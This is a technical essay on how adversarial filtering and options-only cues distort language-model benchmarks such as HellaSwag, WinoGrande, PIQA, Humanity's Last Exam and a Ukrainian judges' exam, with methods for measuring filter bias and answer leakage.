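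The items that AFLite deleted in the first round had human agreement of about 90%, whichever model did the filtering, so they were clear to people. The fall in agreement with strong filters can't be explained by their keeping fewer items alone, because on these two datasets the number of items kept did not shrink steadily as filters got stronger.

Phang and colleagues take the falling agreement as good evidence that AFLite finds the most challenging items. Agreement would also fall if strong models were right about most items with sound answer keys, because a growing share of their apparent mistakes would then come from items with doubtful keys. Disputed items can still be useful if a benchmark asks models to predict how people's answers divide, but they are a poor basis for a ranking when the benchmark counts only one answer as right.

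### Tests that people write to fool a model

The same team looked at Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA (the reading-comprehension questions from *Beat the AI*), two datasets for which people had written new items to defeat a particular model. They trained their models only on ordinary, non-adversarial data for each task.

People wrote the first round of Adversarial NLI to fool BERT-Large. About half the models scored at chance on it, while the stronger ones did clearly better. The later rounds targeted RoBERTa-Large, which scored below chance on them. Most other models scored at chance on these rounds, and only the largest DeBERTas did well. On AdversarialQA, every model tended to do worse when the questions were written to fool a stronger model, but better models generally still scored higher than weaker ones.

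These results resemble those for AFLite but are weaker evidence of an own-base penalty, because only two models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were both targeted by the writers and tested.

A 2022 revision by Phang and colleagues added TextFooler, a program that replaces words in an existing item with near-synonyms until a model changes its answer. TextFooler also made tests harder, and more so when it attacked a stronger model. Across the adversarial methods, Phang and colleagues again found that rankings could be unstable and depend heavily on the choice of model. They advise builders to use caution with any of these methods for evaluation.

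### HellaSwag and the evidence for a milder effect

In HellaSwag, BERT-Large did the filtering and still came first, so a filter model can keep its lead. This doesn't show that the penalty was small, because BERT-Large's closest rival, GPT, was only about the size of BERT-Base, which has a third as many parameters as BERT-Large. GPT also came from the same family as the model that wrote the wrong endings. A model may well assign unusually high probability to text from a closely related model, in which case HellaSwag was unfair to GPT too.

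Comparing GPT with BERT-Base removes the difference in size. The test scores below, from Zellers and colleagues, are in per cent.

| Model | Whole benchmark | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 41.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| BERT-Base | 40.5 | 45.7 | 37.7 |
| BERT-Large | 47.3 | 51.7 | 45.0 |

BERT-Base beats GPT on the video captions but loses to it on WikiHow. Zellers and colleagues suggest that GPT's left-to-right reading may suit the longer WikiHow texts. The filter could also explain the difference, and the data fit both explanations. Human checkers replaced many of the wrong endings for the video captions over several rounds, which would have weakened any bias against BERT there.

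Zellers and colleagues also tried to estimate how hard HellaSwag would be for future models. They rebuilt the WikiHow part with different filters, without human checks, and tested BERT-Large on each version. Filtering with the small stylistic models used for SWAG lowered BERT-Large's accuracy only marginally. BERT-Large scored 63% when BERT-Base was the filter, and about 41% when BERT-Large was the filter.

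They found the 63% reassuring because a model three times the size of the filter was still far from solving the task. But the same figures show how much a score can depend on the filter. BERT-Large gained roughly 22 points when BERT-Base, a smaller model from the same family, did the filtering. Some of that gain must come from BERT-Base being a weaker filter, which would make the test easier for every model. Some may come from the wrong answers no longer being chosen to exploit BERT-Large's particular mistakes. GPT's scores on the same two versions would have helped to separate these effects, since a 22-point gain for GPT as well would suggest that the test had become easier in general.

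### Recent checks for filter bias

Some developers of newer benchmarks have checked whether their filters favoured or penalised particular model families. The two examples here test model behaviour rather than reasoning ability, but filtering can bias their scores in the same way.

In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. They began with 3,350 harmful questions and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five models refused to answer. The five came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. This filter could *raise* the scores of models from those families, because it selects questions that the filter models already refused. Language models then turned the questions into conversations that lead up to the harmful request step by step, and other models scored the replies from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

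The 15 models from the five filter families averaged about 7.3, compared with 6.2 for three models from outside them (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). An unfair advantage could explain this gap, but the families differ a lot:

| Family | Models | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Outside the filter | 3 | 6.17 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |

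Without Claude and GPT, the filter families average 5.96, slightly less than the outside models. Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT score well because their safety training is strong. That is plausible, because if serving as a filter generally raised a family's score, Gemini and DeepSeek should have benefited too. But the comparison cannot rule out that it helped Claude and GPT, because a family that refuses more often would have had more influence on which questions survived.

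The statistics don't settle whether the choice of filter model had an effect. A test across models found no significant difference (p = 0.30), but with only three outside models, it could detect only a very large one. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully exclude a filter effect.

They also point out that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that both filtered questions and took the final test, scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. This is weak evidence against bias. The family average implies that the third Claude model, the older and smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored about 8.0. The three models therefore rank in the order expected from their general ability, whether or not Sonnet had a modest advantage.

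Liu and colleagues separately tested whether models do better on conversations that their own family wrote, adjusting for the average score of each model and each question. Gemini and Qwen showed no clear effect, but Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on Claude's conversations. The family may share a real weakness, or this could be a ceiling effect, because models that already score near 10 cannot gain much on conversations that are easy for other models.

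A more direct test would be to compare the models on the 1,415 rejected questions. If Claude's lead over the outside models were as large there as on the selected questions, the filter would be very unlikely to have caused it.

The CAB benchmark, from Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues' *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2026), tests whether a model's advice changes when a question mentions a different sex, race or religion. A program repeatedly rewrites questions to provoke biased answers from a target model, and keeps those that succeed. The team used five target models and excluded all five from the final evaluation, so that no model would be tested on questions tuned to its own behaviour.

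Some of the nine evaluated models still belonged to the same family as a target model. Staab and colleagues found no significant difference in how often a model gave biased answers to questions tuned to its own family versus the other questions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the least bias overall, although the targets included a GPT and a Claude model.

They also varied how strongly a question had to provoke bias to be included, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence that the exact cut-off did not matter. Unlike Phang and colleagues' test, though, this one kept the same target models, so the ranking could still change if a different model selected the questions.

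Three differences could plausibly make these benchmarks show less distortion than MultiNLI did. Both used five models for selection instead of one. *JMedEthicBench* kept 58% of its questions, whereas AFLite usually deleted more than half of the items in its first round alone. Nearly all the evaluated models were also different versions from the ones used for selection, so the two groups may have shared fewer mistakes.

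### Questions that current models fail

Humanity's Last Exam filters whole questions as people submit them. Phan and colleagues sent a short-answer question to human review only if leading models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The exam appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, and University of Sydney (2026) described it as testing the limits of current AI systems.

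This rule lets through some questions that the models can partly answer. If five models each have a 30% chance of solving a written-answer question, all five will fail it 17% of the time. The organisers also encouraged contributors to modify a question when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. If a contributor makes three attempts and the changes don't affect the difficulty, the chance that all five models fail at least one version rises to 42%. The same models would then solve that version about 30% of the time in the final test.

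Phan and colleagues knew that some questions would behave like this, but chose not to remove questions that the models solved on a later attempt. They write that the low scores are "partially by design", but elsewhere they present the same scores as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts. The gap may be real, but a low score on questions chosen to be difficult for models is not enough to measure it. Scores from experts and models on an unfiltered sample of submissions would be better evidence.

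The filter may also have distorted a result on how well models judge their own reliability. Phan and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in its answers and found calibration errors of 73% to 89%, which they took as a sign that models confidently make things up. But keeping only the questions a model got wrong makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is 80% confident in each of a large set of answers and gets 80% of them right, it was still 80% confident on the questions it got wrong. Models not used in the filtering would show a smaller version of this effect if they make some of the same mistakes. Real overconfidence probably contributes to the measured errors too, but the exam exaggerates it.

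Auditors have focused on errors in the answer key. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research company FutureHouse compared the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published literature and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The exam offered $500,000 in prizes for questions that models had first failed to answer correctly, and FutureHouse attributed the errors to these incentives. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

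Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%. That rate rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, so the gap between the estimates depends partly on what counts as an error. On either estimate, a substantial share of these questions have doubtful answer keys, and the corrected edition by Zhai and colleagues shows that such errors lowered scores across the exam.

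If every question with a wrong answer key passed the model check and the reviewers caught none of them, an error rate of just 3.3% among submissions would produce an 18% error rate in the exam.

### How a builder can measure the effect

A builder who still has the original item pool can measure the own-family penalty directly:

1. Set aside a random sample of the pool and leave it unfiltered.
2. Choose two filter models from unrelated families, with similar accuracy on that sample.
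3. Filter the rest of the pool separately with each model, and cut both results to the same number of items.
4. Score both families on the two filtered sets and on the unfiltered sample, using versions or retrained copies that did none of the filtering.
5. Compare how much each family loses under its own filter and under the other one.

Let a(X, Y) be the accuracy of family X on the set that a model from family Y filtered. The average own-family penalty for families A and B is:

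penalty = ½ × [(a(A, B) − a(A, A)) + (a(B, A) − a(B, B))]

If family A is better overall, its advantage appears in both a(A, B) and a(A, A) and cancels out. If one filter produces a set that is harder for all models, that difference also cancels out. The remainder is the extra drop in a family's score when one of its own members does the filtering.

With ART's published scores for BERT and GPT, the penalty is ½ × [(72.0 − 68.6) + (63.1 − 52.6)], or about 7 points. That is less than half of the 16 or 17 points that each model lost no matter which of the two did the filtering.

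The method works badly when scores are close to chance, because they can't fall much further. GPT scored 52.6% under its own filter, where chance is 50%, so its true penalty may have been larger than measured. A benchmark builder can avoid this by measuring the effect with a more lenient filter.

The sets also need to be large. With 500 items in each, the penalty has a standard error of up to about 2.2 points, so a penalty of less than four or five points would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 5,000 items, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. It helps to test several models from each family, since any one model may be unrepresentative. Including a family that wasn't used for filtering also helps, because its scores show how an unrelated model would perform on each set.

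Items can be faulty even when the penalty is small, because two unrelated model families can share mistakes, and both will fail an item with a wrong key. The overlap between the two filtered sets gives some indication of this. If each filter keeps 20% of the pool and their choices are independent, about a fifth of the items in each set will also be in the other. If the overlap is much larger, the models are failing the same items for a common reason. Relabeling a sample of the shared items can show whether that reason is real difficulty or a wrong key.

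## Checking a finished benchmark for cues in the options

Most users of a benchmark don't have the original item pool, so they can't measure a filter's own-family penalty. They can still check the published items for cues that give away the correct answer. Some of these checks need no model, while others need several models and human judges.

### SWAG without its context

Zellers and colleagues trained and tested BERT-Large on altered versions of SWAG to find out how it had reached 86.7% on the original. When the model saw only the four endings, without the context, it scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, more than twice the chance rate of 25%.

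One way to read such results is to calculate how much of the above-chance accuracy survives:

retained share = (score without the question − chance) / (full score − chance)

For SWAG, the retained share is (74.8 − 25)/(86.7 − 25), or 81%. It falls to 57% when the words are also shuffled. Trichelair and colleagues got lower scores from their own BERT model, but the retained share was also 81%.

The retained share measures how much of a model's success cues could produce. For BERT on SWAG it was 81%, but cues may have produced less of its success on the full task. A model trained on endings alone can learn only how right and wrong endings differ, whereas a model that also sees the context may solve some of the same items by understanding them. Still, because cues could produce most of the success on SWAG, a high score there is poor evidence of reasoning about the context.

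### Trivial rules

The easiest check is to score rules that ignore meaning, such as always choosing the first option or the longest one. A bad result is a score further above chance than luck can explain. If the chance score is *c* and the benchmark has *n* items, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(c(1 − c)/n). That is about 0.4 percentage points for a four-option test with 12,000 items, and 5 percentage points for a two-option test with 100.

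*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* applies several rules to 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges:

| Rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 |
| Always choose the first option | 28.9 |
| Choose the longest option | 27.8 |
| Choose the option with the most words | 30.1 |
| Choose the shortest option | 25.3 |
| Choose the only option that appears word for word in legislation | 12.8 |

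Counting words beats chance by five points, which is far too large a gap to be luck but gives away few answers. In the last row, the search found exactly one of the four options in 19.6% of items, and that option was the key 65.1% of the time. The score is only 12.8% because every other item counts as wrong. Guessing on those items would raise it to 32.9% (0.128 + 0.804 × 0.25), which makes copied wording the best cue in the table. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% when it saw only the options, so it must have used something more.

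Length can affect a model's score even when it doesn't give away the key. In HellaSwag, the key is the longest option in 23% of items and the shortest in 23%, so always picking the longest or the shortest option does no better than guessing. But researchers often test small models by comparing the average log-probability of the words in each option, and Chizhov and colleagues found that this average tends to rise with length. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, was right on 72% of HellaSwag items where the key was the longest option and on 59% of the rest. An auditor should therefore also compare a model's accuracy on items with long and short keys.

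### The options-only test

An auditor can fine-tune a model with the question removed from both the training and the test items, as in the SWAG experiment, or prompt a model with only the options and ask for the best one. Fine-tuning is better at exposing cues, so a chance-level score from a prompted model is weaker evidence that the options are free of them.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran the prompted version with four open models on HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions, unrelated to ART) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects). Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples. The models clearly beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, and larger models tended to do better.

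LLaMA-2 70B got the highest score, 58.5%, on HellaSwag. HellaSwag was the only one of the three benchmarks to combine human-written keys with machine-written distractors, and Balepur and colleagues suggest that differences in style may have revealed the keys. Zellers and colleagues had found the same weakness in SWAG.

The wording of the prompt can change the result by a few points. On 400 items from the Ukrainian exam with the questions removed, GPT-5.6 scored between 46.3% and 52.4% across five wordings. Amazon's Nova Pro stayed close to chance under all five, so the wording alone did not create the effect.

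### Correcting for position habit

Many models prefer certain answer positions, which can be mistaken for knowledge of the options. On the Ukrainian exam items that remained after filtering, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% when given the options without the question. It answered A on 92% of items, and A was the correct answer on 29% of them.

An auditor can estimate what such a habit earns by itself. If the model picks position *j* with frequency qⱼ, and the key is there with frequency gⱼ, then:

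score from habit = Σⱼ qⱼ × gⱼ

For Llama 3.1 8B this is 28.7%, which leaves only half a point of its score unexplained. The habit has no effect on the expected score when the key appears equally often in every position. HellaSwag comes close to this, because always choosing its most common key position would score only 25.4%.

A more direct method is to ask each item four times, with the key in a different position each time, and average the results. A model that always answers A is right only when the key is in position A, so it scores (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. Any position preference that ignores content gives the same average. If a model picks the four positions 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, those are also its accuracies when the key is in each position, and because they add up to 100%, they average 25%. Accuracy above 25% must come from the content of the options.

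*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* used this method on 400 of the filtered items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% when the correct answer was in position A and 65.0% when it was in position D, which shows a strong position bias. Its average of 35.7% was above chance, so it also used the content. GPT-5.6 had almost no position bias and averaged 50.2%. Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, with a 95% interval from 23.9% to 30.4%, which includes chance.

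The four answers to an item are not independent, so the auditor should average their scores within each item before computing the interval. Treating 400 items as 1,600 separate trials would make the result look more precise than it is.

### Filler text and shuffled words

Deleting the question also changes the prompt's format, which could affect a model's score for reasons unrelated to the task. Chizhov and colleagues therefore also tested models on HellaSwag with the question replaced by the filler text "Lorem ipsum". If a model scores well above chance in both versions, the result probably doesn't depend on how the auditor removed the question.

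Ten models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters each scored nearly the same on the two versions, within about two points. Gemma 3 12B, tested separately, was an exception, scoring 64.6% when the question was missing and 52.3% with the filler. Both scores are far above 25%, but the gap is large enough that an auditor should report both.

Shuffling the words within each option helps to identify the kind of cue. If a model given only the shuffled options still scores well, the choice of words must reveal many of the correct answers. If its score falls to chance, the cue probably lies in grammar, word order or the meaning of the whole option. The 60.4% score on SWAG was a bad result for the benchmark because the model had neither the story nor the word order. The test suits fine-tuned models best, since a prompted model may do badly simply because it has rarely seen scrambled text.

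### Agreement between answers with and without the question

Chizhov and colleagues found that, on average, about 68% of predictions on HellaSwag stayed the same when they removed the question. Comparing accuracy with and without the question doesn't show how many answers stay the same.

Llama 3.2 1B was typical. It chose the correct option both with and without the question on 43% of items, and the same wrong option both times on 26%. It was right only with the question on 19% and only without it on 4%. On the remaining 7% or so, it chose two different wrong options.

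Some agreement would occur even if the two sets of answers were unrelated. For accuracies *a* and *b* on a test with *k* options, and with errors spread evenly over the distractors, the expected agreement is:

a × b + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

Llama was right on 62% of items with the question and 47% without it. If the two sets of answers were independent, they would match on about 36% of items. They matched on 69%, which suggests that the options largely determined Llama's choices. The question still helped, since adding it changed many more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

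The result also depends on how researchers obtain the answers. OLMo 2 32B kept 74% of its answers when researchers compared the options' probabilities, but 50% when it was given all the options and wrote the number of its choice. Probability scoring may raise agreement, because the later words of a long option depend heavily on its earlier words whether or not a question comes first. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 32B kept about 70% under either method.

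The items that models solved without the question also overlapped. All ten models were right on 18% of them. Given the models' individual accuracies, this would have happened on about 0.04% of items if their successes had been independent. Some items must therefore have options that make the key easy for many models to find.

Contamination is another possible explanation, since models may have seen HellaSwag's items and answers during training. Chizhov and colleagues argue that it is not the main cause, because models also repeated their wrong answers, which memorising the correct answers would not explain. This argument is persuasive for the small models but weaker for Qwen 2.5 32B, which repeated a wrong answer on only 12% of items, or 3% when it wrote its choice.

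They also found that items with unchanged answers were no closer to HellaSwag's public training items than the others. This test checks for near-duplicates of the training items but would miss a model that had memorised the audited items themselves. Models such as Pythia, whose training data is public, showed the same pattern, which is better evidence against memorisation.

*Artifacts or Abduction* tests for memorisation more directly. Balepur and colleagues kept the question but made the options useless, either by leaving them blank or by printing the correct answer four times. A model could then name the right letter only if it remembered it. Models beat the baseline in only one case, and only barely. The test could miss a model that had seen the items with the options in another order, but together the checks make memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of HellaSwag's leak.

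### Grammar and plausibility of distractors

If the options alone reveal the correct answer, the next step is to read them. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set. It found language errors in 24.1% of the correct options and in at least one distractor on 68.6% of items. Those figures exaggerate the difference between correct options and distractors, because each item has three distractors. If errors occur independently, a 32% error rate per distractor would produce the 68.6%.

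On 85.1% of items, Gemini also marked at least one distractor as utterly implausible, a label reserved for text that makes little sense in any context. One distractor, for example, recommends improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Such an option is easy to reject without reading the question.

The 85.1% is uncertain because people disagreed about what counts as implausible. Two human annotators checked 100 items and agreed on this criterion for only 40% of them. Gemini agreed with one annotator on 79% of items and with the other on 47%. The annotators agreed more often about grammar errors in distractors, on 73% of items. The audit gives good reason to think bad distractors are common in HellaSwag, but the exact share depends on the judge.

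Language errors can make an item easier when they are in a wrong answer and harder when they are in the correct one. Llama 3.2 1B scored 62% overall, 65% on items with language errors in a wrong answer, and 52% on items with errors in the correct answer. An auditor should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

### HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and Global PIQA

Chizhov and colleagues built these checks into a program called BenCheck and ran it on four benchmarks. Each PIQA item gives a practical goal and two possible ways to achieve it. Global PIQA has similar items in more than 100 languages, and the audit used the English ones. The scores below are for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers used a newer Gemma model to look for language errors. The expected agreement comes from the formula above.

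| Measure (%) | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA | Global PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy with the question | 79.2 | 58.9 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
| Accuracy without the question | 64.6 | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Accuracy with filler text | 52.3 | 49.0 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| Same answer with and without the question | 58.8 | 49.6 | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Expected if the answers were unrelated | 54 | 50 | 70 | 71 |
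| Language errors in keys | 12 | 0 | 13 | 12 |
| Language errors in distractors | 60 | 0 | 34 | 15 |

Without the question, Gemma kept 73% of its above-chance accuracy on HellaSwag, 74% on PIQA, 86% on Global PIQA and none on WinoGrande. The Global PIQA result comes from only 100 items, so its difference from PIQA could be due to chance. Global PIQA's distractors contain few language errors, so well-written distractors alone did not prevent Gemma from scoring above chance without the question.

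Filtering history doesn't explain the pattern either:

- **HellaSwag** did not use AFLite. Its builders swapped distractors with BERT-Large as the filter.
- **WinoGrande** used AFLite with RoBERTa's representations. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) puts the filtered development set at 1,267 items, the same number as in the BenCheck audit.
- **PIQA** also used AFLite. According to *PIQA* (2019), the builders fine-tuned BERT-Large on 5,000 examples and filtered the rest using its representations.
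- **Global PIQA** was the work of more than 350 researchers, who wrote it by hand, as *Global PIQA* (2025) describes.

AFLite was used in building both WinoGrande, which has no measurable leak, and PIQA, which is one of the leakiest benchmarks. The form of the options explains this difference better than the filtering does. WinoGrande's options are usually single words that already appear in the sentence, such as "trophy" and "suitcase", and neither is more correct without the sentence. PIQA's options describe ways of doing something, so a model may be able to pick out the sensible one without the question.

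The Ukrainian exam study found the same contrast in law. Its options are full legal statements, which can look true or false even without the question. On LEXam, another set of law questions, the options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. Models that saw only these options scored at chance.

A clean options-only result on WinoGrande is therefore almost guaranteed, and it doesn't rule out cues in the sentence. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed a better test for such items, which keeps part of the sentence but removes what a person would need to solve it. One version deletes the two candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other keeps only the clause with the pronoun, "because it is too large". In both versions, the model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

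They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on WinoGrande and got these accuracies, in per cent:

| Test | Full sentence | Candidates deleted | Pronoun's clause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 89.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| WinoGrande | 71.5 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

WinoGrande appears to have far fewer cues than the older, expert-written puzzles. With 1,267 items, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so 53.1% is only slightly more than luck would explain. But RoBERTa was also WinoGrande's filter model, so a model from another family might find more cues.

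Elazar and colleagues also propose giving credit only when a model solves both questions in a pair, which lowers the score expected from guessing to 25%. A model that follows a cue to the same candidate in both questions then gets no credit. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, the clause-only score fell from 64.9% to 33.9% under this rule. RoBERTa's score on full WinoGrande sentences fell from 71.5% to 58.5%.

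### When a model works out the missing question

A model can also get a high options-only score by guessing the question, rather than by noticing bad grammar or odd wording in the options. If the options are four parts of a cell, a model that knows biology may guess that the question is about producing energy and choose the mitochondrion. This uses knowledge that the test is meant to measure, along with a form of abduction, because the model infers the question that best explains the set of options.

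In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues looked for cues in the options, first by having models judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than showing the models all four options together, so the models seemed to be comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models they could compare did better when judging options separately. This fits with many of HellaSwag's wrong answers looking wrong on their own.

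Next, each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. This was about as accurate as the ordinary options-only prompt on ARC and MMLU. A closer check covered 43 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2's invented question had an answer among the options and the model chose the benchmark's correct answer. The invented question meant the same as the original in 42% of these cases. Models can therefore sometimes guess the original question, but this can't explain all of their success without it.

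Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on three benchmarks. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. All the models scored well above chance without the question, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC, and longer reasoning added little to accuracy.

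They then classified 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models on ARC. Some relied on shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the question. Shallow tricks were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

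That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because a model that picks the key for any reason can then invent a question to fit it. That question is quite likely to resemble the original, while one invented to fit a distractor rarely will. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer. It passed three checks, including one in which GPT-5 predicted the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, but Balepur and colleagues still treat it only as soft evidence.

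One of their examples shows how such reasoning can help repair an item. The question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the engine, on the grounds that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong.

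### BenchMarker's two-part rule

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned this distinction into an automatic check. Three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, try to answer each item from the options and guess what the question was. The program flags a shortcut only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The models find the key without the question.
2. The guessed question does not mean the same as the original.

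Under this rule, the unaltered item about the exothermic reaction counts as flawed if the models pick the engine but guess that the question is about kitchens, and it passes if they guess that the question is about producing heat.

The second condition makes a large difference. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of items from the options alone, but the rule flagged only 6%. In samples of up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks, it flagged 31% of the HellaSwag items, 23% of the SocialIQA items and 12% of the MMLU items.

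To check GPT-5's judgments, the team labelled 271 items by hand. GPT-5 matched the human label on 82% of them, while always answering "no shortcut" would have matched 64%. Cohen's κ was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels nearly as often as two human annotators agreed with each other, which was 84% of the time on a smaller sample.

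However, the human labels covered only whether two questions meant the same thing, so they don't show that a flagged item contains a shallow cue. A model might use sound knowledge to reject three false statements without guessing the question, and the rule would still flag the item. The rule can also clear an item that contains a cue, if the model uses the cue to find the correct answer and then invents a question that fits it.

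With the question present, ten models averaged 73% on flagged items and 77% on the others, weighting each benchmark equally, so the flagged items did not inflate scores in any simple way. Removing them left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Models that can see the question may not need the cues, or the flagged items may have other faults that offset the cues' effect.

BenchMarker also checks items against 19 writing rules from education research. Two of the rules cover cues that a length test would miss. One forbids a correct answer that combines elements from several distractors, since a test-taker can pick the option that shares most with the rest. The other requires every distractor to be plausible. All the sampled HellaSwag items broke at least two rules, and the average item broke more than 40%. BenchMarker also searches the web for copies of items, and it found almost none from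 HellaSwag, which is further evidence against contamination.

Unlike the shortcuts, writing errors affected the ranking. When Balepur and colleagues removed every item that broke two or more rules, some models moved by up to two places, more than after removing the same number of items at random. Models also scored lower on the badly written items, so an audit that checks only for cues that make a test too easy would miss these errors, which matter more than the shortcuts.

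### Problems that an options-only test misses

Some cues depend on the question, such as a correct answer that repeats a word from it. In one item that BenchMarker criticises, the question mentions returning to work in the morning and the correct answer is "leave work". Removing the question removes this cue, so the options-only score can be at chance even when the cue inflates the full score. Elazar and colleagues' partial sentences can reveal some of these cues, but each type of question needs its own version.

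An options-only test also can't detect wrong or disputed keys, because the auditor counts the published key as correct. In HellaSwag, Gemini labeled 8.0% of items as having more than one correct option and 1.1% as having the wrong key. People have to answer the full items to find such problems.

The options-only test also can't show whether a benchmark is unfairly hard for the filter model's family. Suppose models A and B both score 25% on a four-option benchmark when they see only the options. When they also see the question, A scores 45% and B scores 65%. B may reason better, or the filter model may have been a relative of A, and the builders may have kept items whose questions that family tends to misread. The options-only scores are the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires scores on unfiltered items, or on versions of the benchmark filtered with different models.

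The filter can make the options appear to contain fewer cues than they do. If it kept items whose distractors mislead one model family, models from that family will tend to choose those distractors even without the question, which lowers their options-only scores. An auditor who knows which model did the filtering should therefore run the options-only test with strong models from other families.

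## Removing the items a model can guess

A builder whose benchmark fails the options-only test can delete every item that a model answers correctly without seeing the question. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Volodymyr Ovcharov tried this on the 11,990 items of the Ukrainian judges' exam, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the filter model. After this filtering, GPT-5.6 could still guess about half of the answers.

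### How the gate works

Ovcharov calls the filter a gate. For each item, it works as follows:

1. Hide the question, show Haiku the four options in a random order, and ask for one letter.
2. Do this eight times, drawing a new random order each time.
3. Delete the item if Haiku picks the key five or more times.
4. Also delete it if fewer than six of the eight replies contain a readable letter.

Shuffling the options stops Haiku's position habit from counting as knowledge. If the options contain no cue, each try has a 25% chance of success, and the number of hits X follows a binomial distribution:

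P(X ≥ 5) = Σₓ C(8, x) × 0.25ˣ × 0.75⁸⁻ˣ = 0.027, summing over x = 5 to 8

If none of the 11,990 items contained a cue, the gate would delete about 330 by chance, but it deleted 3,862. The eight tries are not fully independent, because the same order sometimes came up twice and Haiku then tended to repeat its answer, but this changes the figures very little.

One item asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The options are to exercise property rights in intellectual work, to dispose of a bank deposit made in their own name, to perform minor everyday transactions, and to perform *various* everyday transactions. The key is the third, which uses the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code. Ovcharov did not save hit counts for individual items, so the counts below are hypothetical. If Haiku recognises the legal phrase, it might choose the key in seven of the eight option orders, and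 the gate would delete the item. If Haiku can only narrow the choice to the last two options and then guesses, it has a 64% chance of four hits or fewer, which would keep the item. The gate is therefore good at removing items with strong cues, but it keeps many with weaker ones.

### What the filter model missed

Before filtering, Haiku picked the correct answer in 38.3% of its tries when it saw only the options. It was right on all eight tries for 1,419 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected by chance. Because a minority of items accounted for so many of the correct guesses, deleting those items looked promising. The filter kept 8,128 items, or 67.8% of the exam, and Haiku's options-only score on them was 20.4%.

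The table shows other models' scores, in per cent, when they were given only the answer options. The excess is a model's score on the kept items minus the score it would get just from its tendency to favour certain answer positions. The scores on deleted items come from a sample of 200.

| Model | Kept items | Position habit | Excess (points) | Deleted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 26.5 | 78.9 |
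| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | 10.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4 | 24.3 | 3.1 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7 | 24.2 | 1.5 | 66.5 |
| Nova Pro | 23.2 | 24.6 | −1.4 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | 0.5 | 33.7 |
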